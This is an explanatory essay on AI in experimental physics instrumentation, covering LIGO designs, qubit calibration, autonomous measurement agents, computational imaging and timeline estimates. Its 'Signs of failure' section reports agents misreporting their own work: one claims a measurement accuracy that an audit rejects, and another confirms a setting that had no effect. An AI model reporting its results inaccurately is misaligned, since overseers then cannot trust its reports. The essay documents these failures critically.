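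Cost is often missing as well. Urania's score doesn't include it, and GRACE did not weigh better particle containment against the price of more crystal. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) proposes optimising detectors, beams and costs together. Until programs do that routinely, someone has to estimate the cost of each design separately.

Even if every part stays within its permitted range, the combination may be beyond current technology. Most of the Urania designs the team studied feed light into the two arms from separate lasers. The all-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, where Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The two lasers would have to be synchronized with extraordinary precision, which may not be possible yet, so the team suggests splitting a single laser instead. The supernova design uses mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which are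 difficult to keep cool in an intense beam.

Small errors in manufacturing can also ruin a design. Krenn and colleagues changed one setting at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then readjusted everything an operator could still adjust, such as laser power. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but a few parts would have to be made very carefully. When they changed all the settings at random by up to about 0.1%, the designs got worse, though not unreasonably so.

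The same percentage accuracy is harder to achieve in some parts than in others. An error of 0.1% in a 4-kilometre arm is 4 metres, and any surveyor could measure more accurately than that. The main beamsplitter in the all-purpose design should let through 4.8% of the light, so the same tolerance requires its transmission to be within 0.005 percentage points of the target. A builder needs to know which parts have tight tolerances and whether a supplier can meet them. Including such errors in the score from the start would be better still, as the team suggests for future work.

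The remaining question is whether anyone understands the design. A design can work without an explanation, but its faults are then harder to find. Even with detectors that people had designed, LIGO's staff spent more than five years tracking down noise. Understanding a design also lets people simplify it, because they need to know why a part is there before they can safely leave it out. For the neutron star design, the team gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler setup.

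### Is design AI's most important contribution?

Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) argues that new instruments have often led to breakthroughs, and that helping to design them might be AI's most important contribution to science. However, somebody still has to build the instrument. The Thirty Meter Telescope has had a detailed design for more than a decade, and LIGO made its first detection 21 years after construction began.

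A good design can be valuable even if it doesn't get an instrument finished sooner. If Adhikari is right about the 10 to 15%, each year of observing with the better LIGO would have covered as much space as 16 to 18 months with the real one. The benefits of a better layout can add up over decades of use, provided the design is ready before construction starts or fits into a later upgrade. Krenn and colleagues think most of Urania's designs could fit the existing LIGO sites without extreme changes.

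The claim in *Nature* is most convincing for small instruments. A laboratory can build a tabletop experiment, find out where the simulator was wrong and try the next design. For large instruments this isn't practical, since nobody will build 59 gravitational-wave detectors to see which works best. The team would first have to test the riskiest parts separately, such as the 10-gram mirrors, and a faster design program cannot shorten those tests.

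## Judging AI that builds, tunes and runs instruments

Even when a design is well understood, someone has to make and assemble the parts, tune the instrument and take measurements with it. AI helps most with tuning and running instruments that people already understand, and least with making the parts.

### Making and assembling parts

AI can design an instrument part and prepare the files for making it. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which an agent (a language model that uses software tools in a loop) spent six days designing a circuit board to deliver microwaves to a tiny crystal flake. The physicists first gave it the laboratory's limits. For example, the copper tracks had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, because the laboratory's milling machine couldn't cut finer ones. After 418 simulations,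 the agent wrote fabrication files for a board whose simulated field was 2.7 times as strong as that of the best design from its first round. The physicists had to correct the agent's physics twice. They were still having the board made and tested in October 2026, so the gain has been shown only in simulation.

Robots are improving quickly at general handling. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model's success rate was 93% for closing a toolbox lid and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0% on both tasks with the previous model. A humanoid robot running the model also sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. The news site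 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

With a 96% success rate at each step, a robot would complete a 50-step assembly correctly only about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰) if nobody corrected its failures. A robot that notices it has dropped a bracket can pick it up again, but a badly seated part inside a sealed vacuum chamber is harder to fix. Aligning a laser also takes much more precision than sorting brackets. DeepMind's tests included pipetting, so robots may take over laboratory chores before they assemble instruments.

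Even a perfect robot would not shorten the longest waits. The Extremely Large Telescope's first 18 mirror segments took almost four and a half years to get from the polishing company to Chile, and very little of that time can have been spent on physical handling. A chip factory has to put each wafer through its steps in order, and a supplier with a full order book will not deliver sooner to a customer who uses robots. AI can still help by finding a mistake before the order goes out, which saves a round of manufacturing.

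Small instruments made from bought parts are a better prospect, because much of the work is getting the parts to communicate. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) assembled a motorised stage, a light source and a current meter by hand, and ChatGPT wrote the code that turned them into a simple scanning microscope. The researchers broke the programming into small steps and tested each one before starting the next. They warn that language models are unsuited to control that requires decisions in under a second.

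### Calibrating 112 qubits

A quantum processor is a computer, not an instrument, but it needs the same kind of calibration. Each of its quantum bits, or qubits, responds to microwaves at its own frequency. An operator has to find that frequency, work out how strong a pulse flips the qubit, and measure how long the qubit holds its state, with each step depending on the one before.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, had an agent calibrate a 112-qubit processor. It finished 108 qubits in 4.7 hours, and the team estimates that an expert would have needed 18 to 24 hours for all 112. The team timed both on a subset of 16 qubits, where the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8. Their results agreed on 14 of the 16. The agent saved time mostly by not pausing between measurements.

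The team describes the run as free of human intervention, but people did a lot of work beforehand. Experts first supervised the agent on a single qubit, checking every plot. They then helped it on a 16-qubit chip of the same type as the large one whenever it met an error it didn't recognise, and the system turned each solution into a reusable procedure. If the procedures failed on the large chip, the team planned to go back and refine them until a run succeeded without help. The 4.7 hours therefore exclude the teaching and any earlier attempts, but include a 1.2-hour phase in which somebody had to reconnect cables by hand.

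The agent also tuned the whole chip slightly less precisely. The expert adjusted each qubit to the point where it was least sensitive to magnetic noise, while the agent stopped near that point, so the typical qubit kept its phase for 7.9 microseconds in the agent's measurements and 14.4 in the expert's. This difference doesn't account for the speed-up, since on the 16 qubits both followed the same sequence and measured similar times. But the work covered only single qubits, and the operations that link them still need to be calibrated.

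### Quieting one of LIGO's control loops

LIGO needs a different kind of AI, because its mirrors need constant correction. They hang from pendulums that filter out fast ground vibrations, but slow ones still tilt them, so a controller measures the tilt and pushes back. Between 10 and 30 hertz, the tilt sensor picks up mostly its own noise, and the controller passes that noise on to the mirrors. Pushing more gently would reduce the noise but might let the mirrors swing out of control.

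Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a small neural network to make this trade-off better. Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute collaborated on the work. The team trained the network in a simulation based on measurements of the real detector, varying the ground motion and the mirrors' behaviour so that it would not rely on one exact set of conditions. The program gave the network a score between 0 and 1 for each range of frequencies and multiplied the scores together, so a controller that kept the mirrors steady but added noise scored badly overall.

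The team ran the finished network on the detector at Livingston without further training. It cut the control noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than thirtyfold, and up to a hundredfold in parts of that range. The tests, in April, August and December 2024, lasted well over an hour in total.

This was only one of the loops that keep LIGO's mirrors aligned, although it was the hardest. The whole detector improved by much less than thirtyfold because its other sources of noise remained. An hour of tests is also weak evidence of performance over months of operation, with earthquakes and ageing parts.

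The trial on real hardware was still very valuable. Buchli and colleagues also used an optimiser to design conventional controllers, which did about as well in simulation, but they judged these too aggressive and unstable to try on the detector. Comparing simulated scores alone would have missed this difference.

### Why agents measure better than they analyse

Language-model agents are already good at working an instrument's controls. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned 37 real experiments in condensed-matter physics into virtual instruments that replay recorded data. An agent might have to sweep a magnetic field and work out a property of the material from the results. The team tested ten combinations of model and software five times on each task, and used another language model to mark the results against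 a list of criteria.

Every combination met 70 to 83% of the measurement criteria, such as setting up a sweep correctly, but only 28 to 46% of the analysis criteria, such as choosing the right formula. To find out why, the team gave nine of the ten combinations clean data and asked only for the analysis. Their analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, which closed about two thirds of the gap between analysis and measurement. The best score rose to 81%.

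So a weak grasp of physics was the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is less clear, because the experiment changed two things at once. The agents no longer had to run the instruments, which fills a model's working memory with commands and replies, or rely on data they had collected themselves. Giving each agent its own earlier data to analyse afresh would separate the effects of distraction from those of poor measurement. The models were several releases old by November 2026, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

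Routine imaging needs less interpretation, and companies have started to sell AI systems that do it. *让电镜自己“上班”* (张, 2026) describes a Chinese electron microscope with a built-in agent. Its maker says it can take 304 images of 38 samples in about five and a half hours after a single set of instructions. That is nearly nine minutes a sample, no faster than a quick human operator, but the microscope can run unattended. The founder admits that it still sometimes fails to find the right part of a sample.

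### HERA's blinded trial

A real experiment has to end in a conclusion that an expert would accept. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, tested whether an agent could reach such a conclusion about two samples of graphene, one with three one-atom-thick sheets of carbon and the other with four. The sheets can stack in different ways, and the agent had to use electrical measurements to determine how they were stacked in each sample. An expert had already measured both samples, and the team hid the answers from the agent and its operator until the agent had finished.

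The agent, HERA, could consult a knowledge base that members of the laboratory had curated. It held 29 measurement recipes, worked examples, papers and rules about evidence. The rules mattered when HERA had to identify the stacking of the three-sheet sample. The sample's resistance oscillates as the magnetic field changes, at one frequency if the stacking is *rhombohedral* and at two if it is *Bernal*. HERA saw only one frequency, which suggested rhombohedral stacking, but the lower of the two Bernal frequencies would have completed at most one oscillation over the range it had measured. The rules allow an agent to call a feature absent only if the measurement could have shown it, so HERA then measured the effective mass of the electric charges and concluded that the stacking was Bernal. A finer scan, which the operator later requested, revealed the second frequency.

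HERA matched the expert on both samples and was equally confident, but two samples are not many. The agent had two possible answers for one sample and three for the other, so guessing would have got both right one time in six. Both samples were Bernal, the more stable arrangement, so an agent that always answered "Bernal" would have scored just as well. Including a rhombohedral sample would have made the test harder.

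The evidence for the knowledge base is stronger. The team removed everything except the software tools and had two models measure the four-sheet sample again. One got the stacking wrong, and the other got it right but with two of its four lines of evidence wrong. Both stopped after about four hours with too little data. The team then had six models plan the main measurement without carrying it out, 300 times in all. Every model planned better measurements on average with the knowledge base, and the typical planned time fell from 5.5 hours to 4.4.

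HERA did worse at first on a new problem, which was to find superconductivity in another graphene device. In its second session, it searched only part of the available range and concluded that the device did not superconduct, although the expert knew that it did. After the operator sent one message pointing out that it had not covered the whole range, HERA found the superconductivity. The team added that advice to the recipe, and later sessions succeeded without help. If nobody had measured the device before, nobody could have told HERA that its answer was wrong.

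### Known instruments and new ones

Running a known instrument is much easier than getting a new one to work for the first time, because somebody has already established that the known one can work, what order to adjust it in and roughly what the result should look like.

Another of Reed and colleagues' projects comes closest to testing the harder task. They asked an agent to commission a spectrometer that uses a diamond sensor to measure the magnetic resonance of hydrogen in less than a billionth of a litre of water. They gave it no settings, so it had to find the magnetic field strength, the resonant frequencies and the length of each pulse. It detected hydrogen after 61 minutes and was ready for its first scored measurement after 3.2 hours. But the physicists had used the apparatus before and wrote the eight steps for the agent to follow. They could also check one of its settings, a delay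 of 0.8 microseconds, against the 0.6 to 0.9 microseconds they had found by hand.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents set up and run experiments at a powerful X-ray source, with one scientist in charge. Such experiments usually need three experts. More agents would not have helped much, because there was one instrument and usually one sample in the beam.

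| Task | Time with AI | Time without | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating qubits (Xu and colleagues) | 4.7 hours | 18–24 hours (estimate) | Procedures learned from experts on smaller chips |
| Commissioning the spectrometer (Reed and colleagues) | 3.2 hours | About 10 hours of an expert's attention | An apparatus known to work and an eight-step protocol |
| Setting up the X-ray experiment (Luthra and colleagues) | About 2 hours | About 6 hours | Tested software, written guidance and a scientist on hand |

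None of these studies tests whether AI can get an unknown instrument to work. The STM team at IBM had to discover that its ceramics moved only half as far as the manufacturers had stated, and no protocol would have included that check. One of the X-ray agents did catch a mistake of that sort. The scientist had given it the wrong distance between sample and detector, and a reference material with a known pattern exposed the error. A useful next test would be to put several such faults into a working instrument, withhold the protocol, and count how many an agent finds.

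### Signs of failure

A damaged sample is the clearest sign of trouble, but a benchmark on virtual instruments can't damage a real sample. In the live tests, people set limits that the agents could not exceed. HERA also stopped by itself when a leakage current rose faster than expected, and waited 11.4 hours for the operator to decide it was safe to continue. A buyer should ask who set the limits and how long the instrument sat idle waiting for an operator.

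Drift that looks like a signal is harder to spot. The spectrometer's hydrogen frequency moved by more than 30 hertz depending on how long the apparatus had rested, while the agent was trying to measure it to within 1 hertz. Reed and colleagues anticipated this, so their score used the actual scatter of the results whenever it exceeded the expected error. Drift therefore made a result look worse instead of better. The agent still claimed it had repeated its record error of 0.97 hertz, but an audit rejected the claim because ten runs at the same settings had a median error of 1.47 hertz. Cai and colleagues' virtual instruments don't include drift, so a high score on them doesn't show that an agent can avoid this mistake.

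Agents can also report that a setting is correct when it has had no effect. In one of the X-ray experiments, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 millimetres, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres.

The last sign is that the AI succeeds only where a person has written the procedure. In every session on the four-sheet graphene, HERA at first misread a pair of resistance peaks that no recipe covered. When Xu and colleagues gave a smaller model instructions for an unfamiliar chip, it repeated the procedure from its training word for word instead of following them. Their larger model followed the new instructions in all six trials, but people had written those instructions too.

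## Getting a new instrument out of existing hardware

Software can improve an instrument that people already have, as a better control program did for LIGO's mirrors. It can sometimes do much more if the hardware records, or could easily record, information that nobody is using. *Computational imaging* means forming an image by calculation from measurements that are not themselves the image, as a CT scanner does. *Does AI Understand Imaging?* (2026) describes the field as designing the optics and the calculation together, instead of taking a picture and processing it afterwards. The usual starting point is

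y = A(x) + noise,

where x is the object, y the measurements, and A a model of how the instrument turns one into the other. A program then looks for an x that would have produced y.

Suppose a detector can't separate two neighbouring points and records only their total brightness, 10. The points could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. If covering half of the second point with a card lowers the reading to 9.5, the second point must be 1 and the first 9. The card lets the same detector separate the points.

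This approach can skip most fabrication because the slow, expensive parts already exist and people know how to run them, but it requires more careful calibration. If the card actually covers 60% of the second point, the reading falls to 9.4, and a program set for 50% will calculate 1.2 instead of 1.

### Locating single molecules

A light microscope blurs a glowing molecule into a spot more than 200 nanometres (nm) wide. Each photon gives a separate estimate of where the centre is, so averaging N of them gives, according to *Recent progress on single-molecule localization microscopy*,

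error in position ≈ σ / √N,

where σ is the standard deviation of the spot. If σ is 100 nm and the camera collects 1,000 photons, the error is about 3 nm.

This works only if the spots don't overlap, and in a cell they nearly always do. In 1995 the physicist Eric Betzig proposed separating the molecules by some other property, such as colour, then locating each one and plotting the centres. He explains in his Nobel lecture, *Single Molecules, Cells, and Super-Resolution Optics* (Betzig, 2018), that there were too many molecules to separate. Seeing detail of 20 nm takes a label at least every 10 nm, so the microscope would have to pick out one molecule from about 500 in the same spot, and the best demonstration of the 1990s separated only seven.

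In April 2005 Betzig and his friend Harald Hess learned about fluorescent proteins that stay dark until violet light switches them on. Very weak violet light switches on only a few at a time, so their spots rarely overlap. The microscope photographs those few and, once they burn out, switches on others, repeating this for about 20,000 frames.

Both men were unemployed. They each put in $25,000 and built the microscope in Hess's living room, partly from equipment he had kept from Bell Labs. They had their data six months after they thought of using the proteins. According to Betzig's autobiographical note, *Eric Betzig*, the journal *Science* published the work in August 2006, after a reviewer demanded a comparison with electron microscope images. Three other groups demonstrated similar methods that year.

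The wait for switchable labels therefore took up most of the eleven years from proposal to publication. But biologists had made a good switchable protein in the early 2000s, so for the last few years the main thing missing was someone who knew about both the protein and the 1995 proposal.

Real errors are larger than the formula suggests. *Super-resolution imaging* puts the typical error in biological samples at about 10 nm. *Single-molecule localization microscopy error is sensor dependent and larger than theory predicts* (Brenlla, Deen and Annibale, 2025) reports repeated measurements of the distances between beads fixed to glass. The scatter was 1.1 to 2.4 times what a more complete formula predicted, depending mostly on the camera. At those ratios, a predicted error of 3.2 nm would really be 3.5 to 7.6 nm. Any laboratory can run the same check on its own microscope.

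### An LED array under an ordinary microscope

Microscope lenses usually offer either a wide view or fine detail. The finest detail a lens can show is roughly

0.61 λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Fine detail scatters light at wide angles, and a low-power lens misses that light.

Zheng, Horstmeyer and Yang (2014), in *Wide-field, high-resolution Fourier ptychographic microscopy*, used a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.08, which can show detail down to about 4.8 micrometres in red light. They put a grid of LEDs under the sample and lit it from one angle at a time, taking a picture each time. When the light comes in at a slant, the lens catches some of the light scattered by fine detail that it would otherwise miss. Each picture is still blurred, but it contains a different part of the detail.

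The camera records brightness but not phase, the same problem that Perutz had with haemoglobin. Zheng and colleagues solved it by calculation:

1. Guess a detailed image.
2. Calculate the blurred picture that the lens would form with one LED on.
3. Keep the calculated phases, but replace the calculated brightness with the measured brightness.
4. Put the corrected part back into the detailed image.
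5. Do the same for every other LED, and repeat until the image agrees with all the pictures.

Phases can be recovered this way because the parts overlap by about 60%, so a wrong phase in one part conflicts with its neighbours. The overlap also increases the number of pictures needed. Even without it, the method would need at least 39, because the combined NA of 0.5 covers (0.5/0.08)², or 39, times the range of detail in a single picture taken at an NA of 0.08.

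The finished image resolved lines 0.78 micrometres wide across 120 square millimetres. That is about 0.9 billion pixels, compared with 7 million for a typical 20-power lens of similar resolution. The hardware was an ordinary microscope and an LED array. But the method assumes a thin sample, and pictures lit by the outer LEDs are dim and slow to take. *Perturbative Fourier Ptychographic Microscopy for Fast Quantitative Phase Imaging* (2025) proposes a faster version that lights LEDs in patterns.

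### Electron ptychography

The method's name comes from ptychography, which Walter Hoppe proposed for electron microscopes around 1969. In modern ptychography, a microscope moves a beam across the sample in small steps and records the whole scattering pattern at each position. *Roadmap for Quantum Nanophotonics with Free Electrons* (2025) explains that the redundancy in these patterns makes up for a lack of prior knowledge about the sample.

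Electron ptychography needed a practical algorithm, which Helen Faulkner and John Rodenburg published in 2004, and then detectors that could record a complete pattern at every step. The 2025 review *Electron Ptychography* highlights a 2024 experiment that resolved detail finer than 0.5 Å in a microscope without an aberration corrector, a costly device that compensates for lens faults. The experiment compensated for them by calculation instead. According to the review, it is too early to say how widely this will work.

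*Imaging thick objects with deep-sub-angstrom resolution and deep-sub-picometer precision* (2025) extends the technique to thicker samples, and *PtyRANNOSAUR* (2026) uses a neural network to speed up the reconstruction. The sharpest results come from hard materials, which survive far more electrons than proteins do.

### A telescope the size of the Earth

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio dishes that observe together. When two dishes record the same source, comparing their recordings gives the amplitude and phase of one of the waves that make up its image, much as each spot does in crystallography except that the phase isn't lost. The farther apart the dishes are, the finer the wave, down to an angle of

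θ ≈ λ / D,

where D is their separation as seen from the source. Dishes on opposite sides of the Earth, 12,700 km apart, would reach 21 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond) at a wavelength of 1.3 mm. The largest usable separation in 2017 was about 10,800 km, which gives 25.

Heino Falcke, Fulvio Melia and Eric Agol proposed looking for the dark "shadow" of the Milky Way's central black hole in *Viewing the Shadow of the Black Hole at the Galactic Center*, which Falcke's history, *The road towards imaging a black hole* (2022), dates to January 2000. Most of the dishes that later took part were built for other work. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation*, describes what had to be added:

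- **Atomic clocks.** The dishes are too far apart to share a clock, so each site has a hydrogen maser. Over 10 seconds its error is about 0.15 trillionths of a second, or 3% of one cycle of the radio wave.
- **Recorders.** The first system that detected structure near a black hole recorded 4 gigabits a second, and the 2017 system recorded 32. Sensitivity grows as the square root of the rate, so this alone made it 2.8 times as sensitive. Sealed, helium-filled disks survived the thin air at 5,000 metres.
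- **A way to combine dishes.** New electronics made 37 dishes of the ALMA observatory in Chile act as one dish 73 metres wide.

Telescopes at three sites first detected structure on the scale of a black hole's event horizon in 2007. In April 2017, the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration used eight telescopes to observe several targets, including M87, a galaxy about 55 million light years away. Seven of them observed M87, which isn't visible from the South Pole, where the eighth is located. The collaboration published its image of M87's black hole two years later.

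| Method | Existing hardware | What it still needed | From idea to trusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation microscopy | Light microscope | Switchable labels | 1995 to 2006 |
| Fourier ptychography | Light microscope | LED array | About ten years after the 2004 algorithm |
| Electron ptychography | Electron microscope | Algorithm, fast detectors | About 1969 to the late 2010s |
| Event Horizon Telescope | Radio dishes | Clocks, recorders, combining electronics | 2000 to 2019 |

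So using existing hardware doesn't guarantee a short wait. The wait was short for Betzig and Hess once they knew about the proteins, because the missing part was ready and one microscope was enough.

### Detail that nobody recorded

In the example with two points, 5 and 5 fit the first reading as well as 9 and 1 do, so no program can choose between them without another measurement or an assumption. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) acknowledges in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that its images always depend on assumptions, because the dishes measure only some of the waves. An image 100 microarcseconds wide with a resolution of 25 microarcseconds contains at most (100/25)², or 16, independent values, however many pixels it has.

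A neural network's assumptions come from its training examples. In localisation microscopy these examples can be very good, because people know precisely how a microscope blurs a point and can simulate as many as they like. Goldenberg, Xiao and Shechtman (2026), in *Deep Learning for Localization Microscopy in 2D and 3D*, report that their group's first network located about 20,000 molecules a second, 10 to 1,000 times as fast as the leading methods of 2018. A later network separates molecules in three dimensions even when their spots overlap. The group optimised it together with an optical mask that shapes the spots.

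Another of their networks, DBlink, turns recordings that would normally give one sharp image every few minutes into video with steps as short as 15 milliseconds. It does this partly by using earlier and later frames, so the result depends on structures moving roughly as they did in the simulated training videos. If they move differently, the video could be wrong and still look smooth.

A reconstructed image can look realistic and still be wrong. The group also trained a network on real microscope images until it could produce convincing pictures of cell structures that don't exist. These pictures are useful as training material, but a reconstruction program could add equally convincing false structures to a real image. Goldenberg and colleagues list the gap between simulated and real data as an unsolved problem. PILPEL, a method they published in 2026, narrows the gap by learning background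 and noise from real recordings while keeping an explicit model of the blur.

Checking that an image fits the measurements catches some invented detail, but not detail that would have left no trace in them. To catch that kind of detail, researchers need a test object whose true appearance is known, or a different instrument, as Betzig's reviewer demanded.

### The ring in M87

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration had no other instrument to compare with, so it had four teams make images separately and forbade them to discuss the work. Two teams used CLEAN, an established method that builds an image out of points. The other two used a newer method that finds images that fit the data and meet conditions such as smoothness. After seven weeks, all four teams had produced an image of a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. The ring's thickness varied considerably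 from team to team, so it was much less certain.

All four teams had the same data and knew what theory predicted. The collaboration therefore tested three automated programs on simulated observations of a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, then applied the settings that worked well on all of these shapes to M87. A program that turned everything into a ring would have failed on the disc and the blobs. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study, argues that the agreement is good evidence because the procedure would have produced a different image if M87 had looked different. It is more skeptical of a later claim to have detected a thinner ring inside the bright one, because the method may produce false positives.

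Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and concluded that the ring is an artefact. They argue that no pair of dishes measured waves about 40 microarcseconds long, and that the collaboration forced all the light into too small a field of view. They also produced a ring from simulated data of a single point. Their own image has a bright core, two knots and a jet. In *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024), they add that the ring doesn't form well if the field is wider than about 100 microarcseconds.

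The collaboration replied in June 2022 that its images were "among the most vetted interferometric images ever published" and that independent analyses had also found the ring. The critics quote this reply in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2022) and object, among other things, that one learned method had been trained only on compact images.

The critics are right about the danger. The collaboration's own paper warns that a badly chosen field of view can create false structure. But their ring from a point is weaker evidence than it looks, because they adjusted the simulated telescope errors to match a ring. Such adjustments cancel if one adds the phases measured by three dishes around a triangle:

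(φ₁₂ + e₁ − e₂) + (φ₂₃ + e₂ − e₃) + (φ₃₁ + e₃ − e₁) = φ₁₂ + φ₂₃ + φ₃₁,

where φ is the true phase for a pair and e the error at each dish. A ring forced onto data from some other object should therefore fit these sums badly.

Observations with more telescopes are better evidence. Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87*, found the ring again in data from 2018, after a dish in Greenland had joined. *Horizon-scale variability of M87* (2025) found it at about the same size in 2021, with two more stations. If gaps between the dishes had created the ring, filling some of them should have changed it. But the same collaboration did this work too.

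A different network, observing at 3.5 mm, also found a ring. *Imaging a ring-like structure and the extended jet of M87* (2024) recovered it with two more imaging methods, although a central ridge in the jet came out fainter than before. This ring is about 64 microarcseconds across, barely more than the 57 that dishes on opposite sides of the Earth could resolve at that wavelength, so it adds only modest support. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), the critics suggest that the other independent ring results have the same origin as the first.

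The ring in M87 is probably real, but the dispute continues. In May 2026 the critics presented "A Probable Image of the Black-Hole Shadow in Sgr A*", about the Milky Way's black hole. They now see a shadow there as well, but in a disc viewed nearly edge-on. They chose the image from up to a billion candidates by how well it fitted the triangle sums. With that many candidates, the best one will partly fit the noise, so a better fit doesn't by itself show that the image is right.

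### Looking for unused information

A good place to start is the information an instrument discards. It may add together light that arrived at different times, miss light from certain angles, or record brightness without phase. The next step is to ask whether a cheap part, such as a switchable label or a lamp, would preserve that information.

Anyone can test this before building anything, by simulating two objects that differ only in the detail of interest and comparing the measurements they would produce:

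d² = Σ (Δyᵢ / sᵢ)²,

where Δyᵢ is the change in each reading and sᵢ its noise. If d is well below 1, the data can't tell the two objects apart, and any program that seems to do so is relying on its assumptions. If d is 5 or more, the information is there. It can be spread very thinly. Ten thousand readings that each change by 5% of their noise give d = 0.05 × √10,000 = 5, although each reading alone looks useless.

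Fisher information, a standard statistical measure, extends this idea to many small changes at once. *Recovery-Oriented Optical System Design Based on Fisher Information* (2026) uses it, rather than the sharpness of the raw picture, to choose the optics. The images improved with two different kinds of reconstruction program, which suggests that the measurements themselves had become more informative.

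The instrument's own uncertainties also have to be small enough. If a plausible error in a lamp's position changes the readings more than the detail does, the program can't tell the two apart unless it can also work out the lamp's position from the data. *Eleven Primitives and Three Gates* (2026) proposes calculating the largest tolerable calibration error before building the hardware. *Data-efficient linear hyperspectral imaging through risk-guided co-design* (2026), carried out partly by an autonomous AI research system, divides the expected error of cameras that record many colours into five sources, so a designer can see whether better optics or more varied example scenes would help more.

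Better software can't recover detail that makes no difference to the readings, but the calculation may show what to change. A fluorescent sample lit by an LED array glows in the same pattern whichever LED is on, so more LEDs add light but no finer detail. Zheng and colleagues suggest projecting patterned light onto such samples instead, because the glow then changes with the pattern.

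## Estimating how much AI would shorten the next instrument

If no existing hardware will do, someone has to build a new instrument, and the wait depends on how much AI shortens each stage. Suppose an instrument would take ten years without AI: two for design, three for fabrication, three for calibration and two for adoption.

If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.2 years. If AI also makes fabrication and adoption twice as fast and calibration three times as fast, the total is 0.2 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.7 years.

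### A bench instrument and an observatory

The same speed-ups affect instruments of other sizes differently. The bench instrument below is loosely based on PCR, which took much longer to spread than to get working. The observatory waits five years for money and approval, about as long as LIGO did, and AI doesn't change that wait. It takes ten years to build, as Rubin did.

| Years | Bench instrument | Ten-year instrument | Observatory |
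|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Waiting for money and approval | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fabrication | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Calibration | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Adoption | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total without AI** | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total with faster design only** | 4.6 | 8.2 | 20.5 |
| **Total with all four speed-ups** | 2.1 | 3.7 | 12.3 |

To see which assumption matters most, we can drop one speed-up at a time and keep the other three.

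| Speed-up that fails to happen | Bench instrument | Ten-year instrument | Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.6 | 5.5 | 16.8 |
| Fabrication | 2.4 | 5.2 | 17.3 |
| Calibration | 2.8 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Adoption | 3.6 | 4.7 | 12.8 |

Faster adoption would save the most time for the bench instrument, faster calibration for the ten-year instrument, and faster fabrication for the observatory. Eliminating the observatory's five-year wait would save as much time as doubling fabrication speed. Once design is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little time. Making it a hundred times as fast would cut the ten-year instrument's timeline only from 3.7 years to 3.5.

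The 3.7-year estimate is probably optimistic. AI agents have set up a spectrometer and an X-ray experiment about three times as fast as people, but both were already known to work. No comparable evidence suggests that AI can double the speed of fabrication. If AI made fabrication only 1.2 times as fast, calibration 1.5 times and adoption 1.3 times, the ten-year instrument would take 6.2 years. These speedups are guesses too, but they show how much the total time depends on the stages after design.

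### Amodei's case for a tenfold rate

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic about biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a broad tool such as genome sequencing or a new kind of microscope. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

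One reason he gives is that a small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. He adds that many of the projects were small and unpromising at first, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He also thinks that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so people could work on them at the same time. But he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments and hardware take time and need a minimum number of repetitions.

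His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from a bacterial defence system. He says people had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This exaggerates how long the idea was missing. In the 1980s biologists had noticed only an odd repeated stretch of DNA, and experiments didn't show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. The editing technique followed in 2012. Better reasoning might have suggested the bacterial system's purpose sooner, but someone would still have had to test the idea.

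Amodei's forecast is about how often discoveries arrive, while the estimates above are about how long each one takes. The two are related by

projects under way = discoveries per year × years per project.

If biology makes one discovery a year and each takes ten years, ten projects are under way at any time. Making ten discoveries a year at 3.7 years each would require 37. So even with all four speed-ups, biology would need nearly four times as many projects running at once, and enough laboratories and staff to run them.

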